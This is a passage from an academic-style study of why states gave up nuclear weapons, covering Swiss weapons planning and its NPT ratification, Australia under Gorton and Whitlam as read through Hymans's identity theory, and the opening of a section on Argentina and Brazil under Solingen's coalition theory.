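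Cerutti thinks the ministers wanted to end a domestic controversy and did not consider how the text would sound abroad. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, told the Swiss ambassador that the text was the end of Swiss neutrality. The Federal Council replied through the press that it had settled a principle and had not decided to acquire nuclear weapons. In October Bindschedler assured the Swedish ambassador that the Swiss army would receive them only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly.

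France broke that monopoly in February 1960. Within weeks the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, and the defence minister, Paul Chaudet, proposed asking the three older nuclear powers and France to sell Switzerland weapons. They also wanted to offer France and Sweden money for a part in their research or tests. The foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, objected that Switzerland would look ridiculous, as though it were copying France to get into the "atomic club". He expected all three older powers to refuse or, worse, only Moscow to agree, to embarrass the Swiss. In April the cabinet sided with him and forbade such approaches unless it gave fresh permission, which blocked the quickest route to a bomb two years before the public first voted on the issue. Cerutti links the decision partly to the arrival of two Social Democratic ministers the previous December.

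### The votes of 1962 and 1963

A popular initiative lets citizens who collect enough signatures put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. The amendment passes only if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the federation's member states. Giovanoli's movement proposed to ban the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of all nuclear weapons on Swiss territory. The Social Democrats, as divided as their Swedish counterparts, responded with their own initiative, which would have required a popular vote on any decision to arm the forces with nuclear weapons.

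| | 1 April 1962 | 26 May 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ban nuclear weapons | Require a popular vote before acquiring them |
| Yes | 286,895 (34.8%) | 274,061 (37.8%) |
| No | 537,138 | 451,238 |
| Turnout | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Cantons in favour | Neuchâtel, Vaud, Geneva, Ticino | The same four and Basel-Stadt |

The political scientist Christian Bolliger (2010), in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*, describes how sharply the 1962 vote on the ban divided the country by language. The ban won 70.7 percent of the vote in Neuchâtel, 63.7 percent in Vaud and 60.5 percent in Geneva, all French-speaking, and 52.8 percent in Italian-speaking Ticino. Every German-speaking canton rejected it, and in parts of central Switzerland fewer than one voter in five supported it. The national Social Democratic Party recommended voting no, but its branches in Ticino and the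 mainly French-speaking cantons recommended voting yes.

Language explains only part of the pattern. The Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale concernant le résultat* (1963) shows that Valais, which is mostly French-speaking, rejected the second initiative by two to one. Fribourg, also mostly French-speaking, rejected it by 8,928 votes to 5,203, while German-speaking Basel-Stadt narrowly accepted it. Catholic conservatives dominated politics in Valais and Fribourg, so the advice of the Social Democratic branches probably carried less weight there.

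Neither vote was on whether Switzerland should have the bomb. Opponents of the ban proposed in 1962 called it premature, because engineers might soon build small, "clean" weapons suited to defence. The Federal Council had said the year before that no decision to acquire nuclear weapons was imminent. *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* (Bolliger 2010) recounts that in 1963 opponents asked citizens to trust their politicians, who could act quickly and keep military secrets. A voter with doubts about the bomb could reasonably vote no both times and leave the matter to the government. The Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, which coincided with the campaigns, also made people reluctant to give up any means of defence. Cerutti judges that the results encouraged the officers and practically obliged the Federal Council to keep the option open.

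### The cost of a bomb and the cost of the Mirage

In April 1963, seven weeks before the second vote, the general staff asked three physicists whether Switzerland could make its own nuclear weapons. They reported in November that the country had too few specialists and, unlike Sweden, nowhere obvious to test. They put the cost of a bomb made from enriched uranium at about 720 million francs over 35 years, and of one made from plutonium at 2.1 billion over 27 years. Neither figure included aircraft or missiles. They concluded that Switzerland could probably afford a bomb.

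The planners' first stage was 50 aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons each, several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Annasohn himself told a group of ministers that so few weapons would not justify the investment. Willy Spühler, a Social Democrat who ran the transport and energy department, thought a strategic deterrent would be nonsense and might attract enemy nuclear strikes. He said he would vote no if he had to decide then.

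The aircraft meant to carry the bombs did the project more harm. In 1961 the government asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 French Mirage fighters. Air force commander Etienne Primault had said in 1957 that a plane like the Mirage could take atomic bombs as far as Moscow. Cerutti finds no mention of nuclear weapons in the cabinet minutes on the purchase, but thinks the general staff probably preferred the Mirage because it could carry them. On 24 April 1964 the government asked parliament for more than half a billion francs extra for the Mirages. On the same day Annasohn asked Chaudet for 20 million francs over three years for uranium prospecting, centrifuges and weapons research.

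Parliament set up the modern Swiss state's first investigative commission, concluded that the government had misled it, and cut the order to 57 aircraft. Annasohn and Primault lost their posts. In June the cabinet gave the nuclear planners one specialist instead of the 20 million francs. Stussi-Lauterburg calls the affair the decisive turning point, and Cerutti reports that the historians he consulted agree that it was important.

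Cost was only part of this cause. The original price of the Mirages was higher than the physicists' entire 35-year estimate for uranium bombs, so if Switzerland could buy the planes, it could also have paid for the bombs at the estimated price. After 1964, however, few politicians would have believed the estimate. The Mirage scandal also removed the bomb's most determined advocates from a programme that the cabinet had been holding back since 1960. This cause was domestic and accidental, since the overspending had nothing to do with a nonproliferation norm or foreign pressure.

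The studies continued after the scandal. In January 1966 the cabinet approved further work that covered uranium centrifuges and fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. Nello Celio, who became defence minister a year later, was surprised to learn of this and wrote to his colleagues that such research clearly suggested an intention to develop bombs. The planners wanted to expand their team from 15 to 52 people, but he allowed only two or three. In 1968 the staff produced a plan for 400 warheads within 15 years at 100 to 175 million francs a year, or roughly 1.5 to 2.6 billion in all. Celio moved to the finance ministry that July, and the following year its officials refused 1.5 million francs for centrifuge development.

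### Lucens and the treaty

In January 1969 part of the core melted in an experimental heavy-water reactor that Swiss engineers had built in a rock cavern at Lucens, in Vaud. In *Das Kraftwerk und die Bombe*, Austria's climate ministry (BMK) credits the accident with provisionally ending Switzerland's nuclear ambitions. The dates are against this. Spühler, by then foreign minister, had proposed signing the NPT five months before the accident, and in April 1969, three months after it, the military department set up a new committee on nuclear questions. A heavy-water reactor is a good source of plutonium, but the 1968 plan relied on enriched uranium, which was cheaper, so the planners did not need one. The accident matters more to the history of Swiss reactor design, which was already losing to American light-water reactors that Swiss utilities had ordered.

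Spühler put his proposal to the cabinet on 20 August 1968. That night Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the indignation in Switzerland made it impossible to sign a treaty that Moscow sponsored. The Federal Council did not sign until 27 November 1969, fifteen months later. The invasion did not revive the weapons programme, and the finance ministry refused the centrifuge money during the delay. Under the security model, a revival would be expected, because the invasion made the Soviet threat more vivid than at any time since the invasion of Hungary in 1956.

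The security explanation is stronger on the military usefulness of a Swiss bomb. Spühler told the cabinet that the treaty would do the country no serious military harm, because nuclear weapons did not seem likely to improve its defence. He told parliamentary committees that the case for tactical weapons rested on the idea of a limited nuclear war, which did not stand up to examination. He also mentioned the treaty's humanitarian value, but his military argument did not depend on it.

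Switzerland took more than seven years to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty after signing it. Cerutti follows the historian Reto Wollenmann in attributing the delay to opponents in parliament, above all in the upper chamber, the Council of States. Their opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because the Federal Council did not send parliament its message on the treaty until October 1974, almost five years after signing. Parliament approved the treaty on 14 December 1976, and Switzerland deposited its ratification on 9 March 1977, according to the official Swiss text, *Vertrag über die Nichtverbreitung von Kernwaffen* (1968).

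### The last planning committee

In April 1969 the military department founded the Working Committee for Nuclear Issues to preserve enough knowledge for Switzerland to count as a threshold country, one that could build a bomb if it chose. The planners had in mind an emergency in which the NPT collapsed and West Germany acquired nuclear weapons. A policy document from after ratification stated that Switzerland should take every step the treaty allowed to keep threshold status, an approach Levite calls hedging.

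This hedge was very limited. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years. Its budget for 1970 to 1972 was 67,949 francs, including the salaries of two physicists. Members discussed how the country might discreetly buy and store natural uranium, but nobody told them that five and a half tonnes was already stored in a federal powder factory at Wimmis, although a magazine had reported it in 1958. The Federal Council placed this stock under international control in 1981.

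By the mid-1980s the committee's members doubted its purpose. In December 1985 its chairman asked the defence minister to have the cabinet confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold country, and the minister responded coolly. In 1987 the Social Democratic politician Paul Rechsteiner asked in parliament whether the group still existed and why. The committee then asked to be dissolved, and Arnold Koller, the defence minister, approved the request on 1 November 1988. Officials kept the option on paper for nineteen years after signing the treaty, but no government tried to use it in that time.

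### Foreign uranium and the nuclear trade

Switzerland depended on other countries for its uranium. Scherrer's commission approached China in 1947 and later South Africa without success. In 1954 Belgium sold Switzerland ten tonnes from its colony in the Congo, about half of it for the army, after the United States and Britain had agreed. The army's share would have been enough for perhaps one bomb, and only after enrichment, which Switzerland could not do. Foreign suppliers could slow the programme without threatening Switzerland. American officials were alarmed when they learned of the physicists' 1963 study. Stussi-Lauterburg thinks that Swiss plans probably strengthened Washington's interest in a nonproliferation treaty, because other countries might copy them. Neither he nor Cerutti describes an American ultimatum like the one Gerzhoy finds in the West German case.

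The army also depended on domestic industry. Chaudet observed in 1956 that military work had come first in the great powers, whereas any Swiss military use of atomic energy would depend on civil progress. In October 1965 the cabinet agreed that civil nuclear work had clear priority. From then on, a weapons option that endangered access to foreign fuel or technology would have harmed the industry needed to make the weapons.

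The NPT offered that industry good terms. Article IV protected civil nuclear energy, and Spühler assured parliament that the inspections would be bearable. Article III also obliged exporters to require safeguards on what they sold, so the exporting countries had to agree on which goods this covered. A Swiss official, Claude Zangger, chaired their talks from 1971, before Switzerland had ratified the treaty.

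Etel Solingen's theory would predict that a country as dependent on exports as Switzerland would choose restraint. But Switzerland was just as dependent in 1958, when its government declared itself in favour of nuclear weapons in principle. Trade interests can help explain why the treaty was acceptable once ministers had stopped wanting the bomb, but they do not explain well why ministers changed their minds. They also did not reliably lead industry to support nonproliferation. The historian Peter Hug, who studied Swiss relations with apartheid South Africa, found that Swiss firms, including the engineering company Gebrüder Sulzer, were mainstays of South Africa's secret weapons programme.

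### Neutrality and the fear of standing alone

In 1962 both sides appealed to neutrality. Opponents of the initiative to ban atomic weapons said that only a strong army could defend it. Supporters replied that a neutral country and the cradle of the Red Cross should not seek atomic bombs, and that buying them would bring Switzerland closer to NATO. The next year ministers divided in the same way over the partial test ban treaty. Chaudet said that signing would breach neutrality by siding with Washington, Moscow and London against France and China. Friedrich Wahlen, the foreign minister, answered that Sweden and other neutrals had signed and that refusing risked isolating Switzerland. Wahlen won, although the government insisted that it remained free to decide about nuclear weapons. According to the historian Chris Tudda, the Soviet Union took this insistence as a sign that Switzerland might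 turn its civil technology to military use.

Neutrality alone could not decide whether Switzerland should build the bomb, since it supported either answer. Other states changed their view of what neutrals should do, and Sweden's example was important in this. In the 1950s, supporters of a Swiss bomb pointed to Sweden's research as proof that a neutral country could seek one. Before Switzerland signed the NPT, Swedish officials told the Swiss that neutrals had a duty to join. Bindschedler had used the word "duty" in 1958 for acquiring the weapons. Sweden's influence is close to what Rublee calls identification, though the Swiss followed its example both toward the bomb and away from it.

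Fear of isolation was a social pressure from abroad, with no threat of punishment. Spühler warned that if Switzerland stayed out of the treaty, foreigners would ask what the Swiss wanted with their atom. This worry grew as West Germany moved towards signing, because Switzerland would no longer have company outside the treaty. Willy Brandt's new government had announced that it meant to sign, and did so on 28 November 1969, one day after the Swiss. The expectation of a German signature may therefore have influenced the Swiss decision. That would also fit the security model, since a German bomb was the danger Swiss planners most wanted to insure against. The evidence does not show whether fear of isolation or security mattered more.

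Reputation explains why Switzerland joined the NPT better than it explains why the weapons programme ended. By 1969 the key ministers had already denied the programme money and staff because they thought it cost too much, doubted its military usefulness and distrusted its planners. Celio opposed the bomb but still thought it wrong to sign the treaty without getting something in return. Other countries' opinion of Switzerland helped decide whether it would make its decision against the bomb binding.

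The argument has returned over the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, which forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons or help anyone else with them. *Switzerland, Nuclear Disarmament and the Origins of the Ban Treaty* (Schepers, 2023) describes a Swiss government report of June 2018 that advised against joining at once and recommended a later review. The report objected partly that membership would limit Switzerland's freedom to seek protection from nuclear-armed allies if it were attacked. Both chambers of parliament nevertheless asked the government in 2018 to sign. The Federal Council again decided against joining in March 2024, and that July supporters of the treaty began collecting signatures for a popular initiative to force Switzerland to join.

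The Swiss government's *Nuclear non-proliferation* (2026) still calls preventing the spread of nuclear weapons a priority and puts the IAEA and export controls at the centre of the effort. In 1962 opponents of a ban wanted to keep open the possibility of a Swiss bomb, while today's opponents want the option of protection by another state's nuclear weapons.

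## Australia from 1968 to 1973

In Australia the bomb's strongest advocate was John Gorton, prime minister from January 1968 to March 1971, whereas in Switzerland the strongest advocates were officers, and the cabinet held them back. Australia had uranium, a research reactor and nuclear scientists, and its leaders had feared Chinese communism for nearly twenty years. Yet it signed the NPT in 1970, ratified it in 1973 and never started a weapons programme.

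In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), the political scientist Jacques Hymans recalls that the Australian evidence made him revise his theory of why leaders want the bomb. The case therefore illustrates his theory well but is a weak test of it.

### Fear and pride

In the *Introduction* to *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans asks why any states have built nuclear weapons, whereas most writers on proliferation ask why so few have. He doubts that the NPT explains the small number, because many states could have built the bomb but had not done so before the treaty began to carry much weight in the mid-1970s. He thinks the treaty has looked so successful because few leaders wanted nuclear weapons.

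Hymans also argues that the decision to build the bomb is so large that no one can calculate its consequences. In 1965 the political scientist Stephen Cohen listed thirty-four arguments about the bomb that he had heard among Indian elites, and many of them cancelled each other out. Indian elites disagreed, for example, about whether the bomb would deter an attack or invite one, and whether it would raise India's prestige or alienate other countries. Hymans thinks a leader who cannot work out the consequences falls back on a stable idea of the nation that he brought into office.

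This idea is the national identity conception, which a leader forms by comparing the nation with the outsiders who matter most to him. Hymans calls these outsiders "key comparison others", and they may be one country, a bloc or foreigners in general. *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* (2009), the online edition of the book's second chapter, sorts these conceptions along two dimensions.

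The first dimension is whether the leader sees the outside power as an enemy. An oppositional leader does, while a sportsmanlike leader may compete hard with that power but believes that both countries belong to some wider community. The second dimension is how the leader ranks the nation against that power. A nationalist leader believes the nation is naturally at least the other's equal, while a subaltern leader believes it ranks below the other and always will. The two dimensions combine to give four types.

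| Type | Emotion | Wants the bomb? | Resists the nonproliferation regime? | Seeks a nuclear guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely | Ambiguous to likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely | Ambiguous to unlikely |

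Fear makes a leader overestimate the threat, think less carefully about it and want to act quickly. He also wants to feel less afraid, and a symbol of power can help with that even if it makes the country no safer. But fear may also lead people to avoid a confrontation. A leader who feels fear without pride doubts that his country could build a force able to survive a first strike, worries that its allies would leave, and looks for a stronger country to protect it.

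Pride makes a fearful leader expect his country to succeed, worry less about accidents and prefer to act alone even when cooperation would work better. He therefore wants the bomb for its own sake as well as for defence, and is likely to decide quickly. A proud leader who fears nobody sees no need for the bomb.

Hymans claims that an oppositional nationalist coming to power is almost enough to produce a decision to build the bomb, if three conditions hold. The state must have some nuclear experience and fairly intense dealings with the outside power, and the leader must have a fair degree of control over the state.

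### Scoring leaders by their speeches

The theory needs evidence of a leader's type that does not come from his nuclear policy. Otherwise anyone who wanted the bomb would count as an oppositional nationalist, and the theory could never be proved wrong. Hymans first planned to score history textbooks, assuming that a country's leaders share one national identity. He switched to political speeches after finding in the archives that leaders of the same country held very different ideas of that identity.

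He uses quantitative content analysis, which means applying fixed rules to a text and counting the statements of each kind. He learned its value as a student in Paris, where he was sure that French textbooks were biased against the United States until he counted their positive and negative statements and found he was wrong.

The coding rules in his dissertation were so elaborate that readers could interpret the results in different ways. For the book he wrote much simpler rules and scored the leaders again almost from scratch, with mostly minor changes in the results. *Measuring leaders' national identity conceptions* (2009), the chapter on method, limits the coding to how a leader positions the nation in relation to its key comparison others. Each leader receives one score for opposition and another for nationalism, which are plotted on a graph.

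Hymans (2009), in *Conclusion*, reports that only five of the dozens of leaders he studied in France, Australia, Argentina and India were unambiguously oppositional nationalists. Two of them, Pierre Mendès France and Atal Behari Vajpayee, made the decisions that gave France and India their arsenals. A third, Gorton, tried to do the same for Australia, but his cabinet resisted him and he failed.

Speeches are imperfect evidence of what a leader believes. Sagan's distrust of leaders' own explanations matters less here, because the coding ignores the reasons they give for nuclear decisions. But a politician who already wants the bomb may exaggerate the enemy's threat and the nation's strength to win support, and his scores would then reflect his nuclear policy. The safest evidence would be speeches from before he took any position on the bomb. Such speeches are hard to find for Gorton, who was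 calling for Australian nuclear weapons eleven years before he became prime minister.

### Menzies, Holt and Gorton

Robert Menzies, who governed from 1949 to 1966, feared Asian communism and believed that Australia could not resist it alone. In *Isotopes and Identity*, Hymans (2000) calls this outlook "opposition without nationalism", which corresponds to the "oppositional subaltern" in his later book. Menzies wanted to tie Britain to Australia's defence, so in 1950, without consulting his cabinet or asking for anything in return, he agreed to let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia.

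Menzies came closest to wanting the bomb in June 1961. The chiefs of staff reported on 6 June that China might explode a device by the end of the year. A week later the cabinet agreed to support a British proposal for a test ban if London recognised an obligation to provide Australia with a nuclear capability if it ever needed one. The Australians had in mind a last-minute transfer of British weapons in a major war. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, mentioned the American law against sharing atomic secrets, and Australia dropped the request. By 1963 the chiefs thought a Chinese test unlikely before 1964, and Australia joined the partial test ban without asking for anything in return.

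China tested a bomb in October 1964, but neither Menzies nor his successor, Harold Holt, responded with a weapons programme. They sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. Holt's government also agreed to host an American submarine communications station and two satellite stations, which probably put Australia on the Soviet target list. Hymans interprets this as a risk Australia accepted to keep the United States interested in its survival.

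Gorton feared China as much as they did but had more confidence in Australia. In 1957 he told the Senate that the country should have "some measure of atomic or hydrogen defense" and not rely only on its allies' weapons. Menzies had called himself British to his boot-heels, and Gorton said he was Australian to his. *The Prime Minister and the Bomb* (Clohesy and Deery, 2015) also traces the campaign for an Australian deterrent to the 1950s, when Menzies preferred the American or British nuclear umbrella.

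Gorton became prime minister after Holt drowned in December 1967. The governing parties wanted a fresh face but did not share his views on defence. In February 1968 a planning committee in the Department of Defence recommended joining the NPT, and on 21 March the senior officials of the Defence Committee debated the recommendation. James Plimsoll, head of the Department of External Affairs, argued that the treaty would restrain other countries, especially Indonesia, and preserve the American alliance, which mattered all the more because Australia could not build a credible deterrent.

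C. L. S. Hewitt, Gorton's principal secretary, and Philip Baxter, the head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, replied that it could. Hewitt objected to foreign inspectors. Sir Henry Bland of the Department of Defence said that nobody could expect Australia to go along with the United States on everything, and Plimsoll told his minister that he found this attitude disturbing.

Officials proposed that Australia sign the treaty without ratifying it. Gorton told the British high commissioner that it was stupid to sign a treaty one did not intend to ratify, and that he would resent any pressure from London and Washington. But he accepted the compromise in February 1970, shortly before the treaty came into force. His government believed it had kept its nuclear option, so the signature was not a renunciation.

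### The Jervis Bay reactor

While the treaty debate went on, officials at the Department of Supply and the commission's scientists estimated the cost of making nuclear weapons. A power reactor that produced enough plutonium for 30 fission weapons a year would cost 144 million Australian dollars, including extra research, and take no more than seven to ten years. A plant that enriched enough uranium for at least ten hydrogen bombs a year would cost 184 million over a similar period.

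Gorton knew that most of his government opposed a bomb, so he presented nuclear power mainly as economic development. In October 1969 he opened his election campaign with a plan for a 500-megawatt nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales. The government asked for "indigenous fuel", so bidders had to offer either a reactor that ran on natural uranium or enrichment technology. This condition appealed to people who wanted economic independence and also suited a weapons programme. David Fairbairn, the minister for national development, wrote in his recommendation that the reactor would produce six tons of plutonium over 25 years, for use in breeder reactors "or other special purposes".

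Secrecy then worked against the plan. Of the scientists involved, only Baxter knew what Gorton intended, so the commission compared the bids on engineering and price. Baxter wanted the Canadian CANDU, a heavy-water reactor that ran on natural uranium and was the most useful of the designs for weapons. Maurice Timbs, the commission's executive commissioner, wrote to Baxter in 1970 that an independent report had found only a British and a German design worth further study. The commission's scientists chose the British reactor, and Baxter accepted their judgement. One of the scientists, Keith Alder, said that no one in their right mind would try to make plutonium in it.

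Gorton lost office in March 1971, before the cabinet had decided whether to build the reactor. His successor, William McMahon, had earlier asked the Americans to press Gorton to sign the NPT. McMahon thought the reactor was too expensive and incompatible with Australia's signature of the treaty, and he stopped the project. Hymans calls this a cancellation in one place and a deferral in another, but either way the next government ended the project for good. McMahon continued talks with France on a uranium enrichment plant, which promised large profits. Baxter's notes from this time include estimates of how many bombs such a plant could supply.

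In 1999 Gorton told the Sydney Morning Herald that the Jervis Bay reactor could have supplied electricity and, if the country later chose, an atomic bomb. Hymans believes that Gorton had already privately decided to build one. The remark also fits what Levite calls hedging. The difference matters because Hymans's theory predicts that an oppositional nationalist will decide quickly. In three years Gorton got no further than planning a power station that might later have been useful for weapons.

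### Whitlam and ratification

The Labor Party won the December 1972 election, and the new prime minister, Gough Whitlam, ratified the NPT in January 1973. He cancelled the Jervis Bay project for good and removed Baxter and the physicist Ernest Titterton, who had also promoted a bomb, from their advisory posts.

Hymans describes Whitlam's outlook as "non-oppositional nationalism", which he calls sportsmanlike nationalism in his later book. Whitlam talked constantly of Australian independence but did not fear China, and he quickly recognised its communist government. In December 1973 his defence minister, Lance Barnard, repeatedly said that Australia faced no foreseeable threat for fifteen years. The theory correctly predicts that such a leader would not want the bomb but would want advanced nuclear technology. Whitlam supported uranium enrichment research and found a new partner for it in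 Japan.

Hymans's theory is better at explaining why a leader does not want the bomb than why he gives up the right to it. Hymans expects sportsmanlike nationalists such as Whitlam to resist the nonproliferation regime because it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, but Whitlam ratified the NPT within weeks of taking office. He also kept the American alliance. Hymans allows for such exceptions by saying that ordinary politics may decide questions smaller than whether to build the bomb.

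Labor also had a position before Whitlam became prime minister. In 1971 William Morrison, who spoke for the party on foreign affairs, told an American diplomat that the push for an Australian nuclear weapons capability was irresponsible and that a Labor government would sign the NPT. Another Labor prime minister would probably have ratified it too. This evidence fits Sagan's domestic politics model as well as it fits a theory about one man's conception of his nation.

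In the campaign that followed, Australia applied its new policy selectively. When France announced atmospheric tests in the South Pacific in 1973, Australia took it to the International Court of Justice and let trade unions boycott French goods. The government was almost apologetic about China's tests. If a norm against nuclear weapons had been the main motive, Australia should have treated both countries similarly. Hymans explains the difference by saying that the French tests in Australia's own region offended its pride, and that Labor wanted to make peace with China after decades of hostility.

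### The alliance, the cost and the departments

The events of Gorton's years give little support to the view, held by historians for decades, that Australia ratified the treaty mainly because of specific American security assurances. President Richard Nixon did not press Gorton hard to sign, even when McMahon asked Nixon to do so, and in 1969 Nixon announced that allies would have to carry more of their own defence. The chapter *"Acceptance" of US END, 1968–1973* (END stands for extended nuclear deterrence) argues that Australia's gradual acceptance of the American umbrella had little to do with specific guarantees. It attributes the end of the nuclear option to regional changes that coincided with the arrival of a prime minister who had no interest in nuclear weapons.

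According to *From Ambivalence to Influence*, a study of the treaty negotiations, the quarrel inside Gorton's government led Australia to demand concessions from the United States, which then shared its interpretation of the treaty with its allies. This probably made signing easier, but it cannot explain why Australia renounced nuclear weapons, because Gorton signed without meaning to ratify.

Changes in the region are a more serious rival explanation. Hymans (2009), in *Australia's search for security*, rejects the common view that Australia did without the bomb because it faced little threat, and argues that its strategic position was objectively less certain in 1972 than ten years earlier. But official strategic assessments had begun to change before Labor took office, and the previous government's ministers resisted or ignored them. Officials may have come to see the region as safer,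 and the election then brought in leaders willing to believe them. Because the two changes came so close together, the Australian record alone is not enough to judge how much each mattered.

A supporter of the security model would also dispute Hymans's reading of the 1960s. In 1968 External Affairs told its minister that a credible deterrent would need missiles or aircraft of intercontinental range and the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. It added that Australia's cities were too vulnerable. Hymans sees a subaltern identity in this advice because the officials counted distance as a handicap and ignored the protection it gave. He also notes that Australia was already buying F-111 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. But the officials' point about surviving a first strike was sound military reasoning that a confident nationalist could also have offered.

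If the official estimates were right, Australia could have afforded a bomb. Cost still ended the Jervis Bay reactor project, because Gorton had hidden its military purpose and McMahon, who did not want a bomb anyway, could judge it as an expensive power station.

Jim Walsh's *Surprise Down Under* (1997) gives departments a larger role. Walsh divides the history into an attempt to obtain weapons from abroad (1956–1963) and an attempt to develop them at home (1964–1972), as does Broderick (2017). Walsh argues that pressure from below pushed Menzies into the 1961 request. Hymans replies that such pressure should have kept growing, but that by Walsh's own account the government took no further steps from September 1961 until after the Chinese test.

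Baxter's career also counts against the departmental explanation. He failed to get a plutonium programme under both Menzies and Holt, and under Gorton his own commission's scientists rejected the reactor he wanted. Departmental rivalry explains Gorton's failure much better, since External Affairs and his cabinet colleagues opposed him throughout.

### Objections to the theory

In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) reviewed the book together with one by Solingen. They counted both among the best research on proliferation but found in them "a tendency to overinterpret evidence". The External Affairs advice of 1968 shows how this can happen, since a scholar looking for identity can read it into an ordinary military argument.

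Leah (2010), in *Three visions of the bomb*, objects that the 2000 article divides Australian history into neat phases, each with its own identity. Leah argues that several visions of nuclear weapons have coexisted, and that since the 1980s Australia has belonged to a nuclear-free zone while hosting facilities important to the command of the American arsenal. The later book partly avoids this objection because it assigns identities to leaders rather than the whole country. But the change of 1972 outlasted Whitlam's government. The Liberal government that replaced it in 1975 did not reopen the nuclear option, and its prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, made his first foreign visit to Beijing. An explanation based on Whitlam's conception of Australia must also show why his opponents came to share so much of it.

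The four country studies also provide less independent evidence for the theory than their number suggests, because Hymans revised the theory after studying Australia. When he arrived there in October 1998, his hypothesis was that fear and hatred of an enemy were enough to make a leader want the bomb. He found that every prime minister from Menzies to McMahon feared Asian communism but that only Gorton pushed hard for nuclear weapons. On the flight from Sydney to New Delhi, he added pride as a second dimension and reclassified the prime ministers, which left Gorton as the only oppositional nationalist. Australia therefore cannot confirm that pride matters. The better tests are the countries he studied afterwards, above all Argentina, where he expected to find a weapons programme and concluded that there had never been one.

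Hymans defends studying only four countries by arguing that intensive research inside a country is the only way to correct the outsiders' guesses, often from American agencies, that dominate the literature on proliferation. He thinks a fifth or sixth country would add little. He chose two countries that had built the bomb and two that had not, though his language skills also influenced the choice. The more serious limit is that he found only five clear oppositional nationalists, so one misclassified leader could change the result considerably.

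Gorton's case also raises the question of whether one leader is enough to get a state the bomb. Australia had nuclear experience and an enemy that seemed dangerous at the time, so the theory can explain his failure only if he lacked control over the state. Hymans expects lack of control to matter less often than one might think, because even a leader with a powerful cabinet usually controls the country's nuclear institutions, but Gorton did not. If scholars wait until a leader has failed to decide that he lacked control, no failure can count against the theory. Testing it would mean judging his control beforehand, for example from how often his cabinet had overruled him on other matters.

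In Hymans's account, a leader who wants the bomb may still not get it, because scientists may fail or other politicians may intervene. His second book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), examines why many weapons programmes are slow or fail after a leader has ordered them. He blames much of this on leaders who interfere with their scientists and so destroy the professional motivation that the work depends on. Gorton's failure was different because his cabinet stopped him before he could order a weapon.

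## Argentina and Brazil from 1980 to 1998

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were military dictatorships that refused to join the NPT, and both were secretly learning to enrich uranium in plants closed to international inspectors. By 1998 both had renounced nuclear weapons, let each other's inspectors into their plants and joined the treaty. Etel Solingen cites this change as evidence that a government's nuclear policy depends on whether its supporters gain or lose when the country opens to the world economy. Hymans explains Argentina's policy by how the country's leaders saw their nation. Several scholars think the two neighbours never had much to fear from each other.

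### The two coalitions

Solingen's theory covers fence-sitters, her word for second-tier states that have neither built the bomb openly nor effectively renounced it. She leaves out the first five nuclear powers because she thinks military competition explains their decisions almost entirely. Fence-sitters made their choices later, when the world economy was highly integrated and international institutions lent money and set many of the terms of trade. Her book *Nuclear Logics* (2007) concentrates on the years since the NPT, so all the states she compares faced the same treaty. Switzerland's 1958 declaration in favour of nuclear weapons therefore falls outside the theory, although the country already depended on exports.

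She argues that the dangers facing fence-sitters stayed much the same for thirty years while their nuclear policies changed. Protection by a great power does not explain the changes either. American or Soviet commitments did not stop North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan or Israel from seeking the bomb, and Argentina and Brazil changed course without any such commitment. Democracy does not explain the changes, since elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on mutual disarmament, while generals began nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil.

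In her view, two kinds of coalition compete for power in industrializing countries. One wants lower trade barriers, more foreign investment and a smaller state sector. The other wants to keep the trade protection and state spending it depends on.

| Coalition | Members | Why they belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Outward-looking | Large banks and owners of money they can move abroad | They depend on good relations with foreign lenders and investors |
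| Outward-looking | Exporters, their suppliers and their skilled workers | They sell abroad and can survive without protection |
| Outward-looking | Central banks and other monetary agencies | Economic reform increases their power |
| Outward-looking | Managers, scientists and technical professionals | Their work depends on an open exchange of knowledge |
| Inward-looking | Firms that compete with imports | They rely on the home market and on ties to the state |
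| Inward-looking | Unskilled workers, state employees and small businesses | Spending cuts and foreign competition threaten their incomes |
| Inward-looking | Politicians who hand out jobs in state enterprises | Privatization would end their patronage |
| Inward-looking | Armed forces that import their weapons | Austerity programmes cut their budgets |
| Inward-looking | Nationalist movements and, in the Middle East and South Asia, radical religious ones | They resent foreign lenders and Western rules |

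An outward-looking coalition need not be democratic. Solingen calls such coalitions "liberalizing" instead of "liberal" because the state often directs the economic opening, one sector at a time.

These interests affect nuclear policy through foreign trade and finance. Since the 1970s, states that kept their nuclear intentions ambiguous have lost some access to markets, capital, investment and technology. The United States passed laws to penalize such states, and the main exporters of nuclear equipment organized the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1977 to control what they sold. These measures give people who never thought about nuclear policy a reason to care about it. A firm that wants to import advanced computers, for example, has no reason to object to its government's refusal to renounce the bomb until that refusal threatens the imports.

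Reformers also have a domestic reason to end an ambiguous programme, because doing so takes money and influence from their opponents. Such a programme is usually a large state enterprise with a budget that few outsiders can examine, and the officials, officers and firms that depend on it tend to oppose economic reform. A government that accepts inspection has to be more open about what the programme costs, which makes the programme easier to cut.

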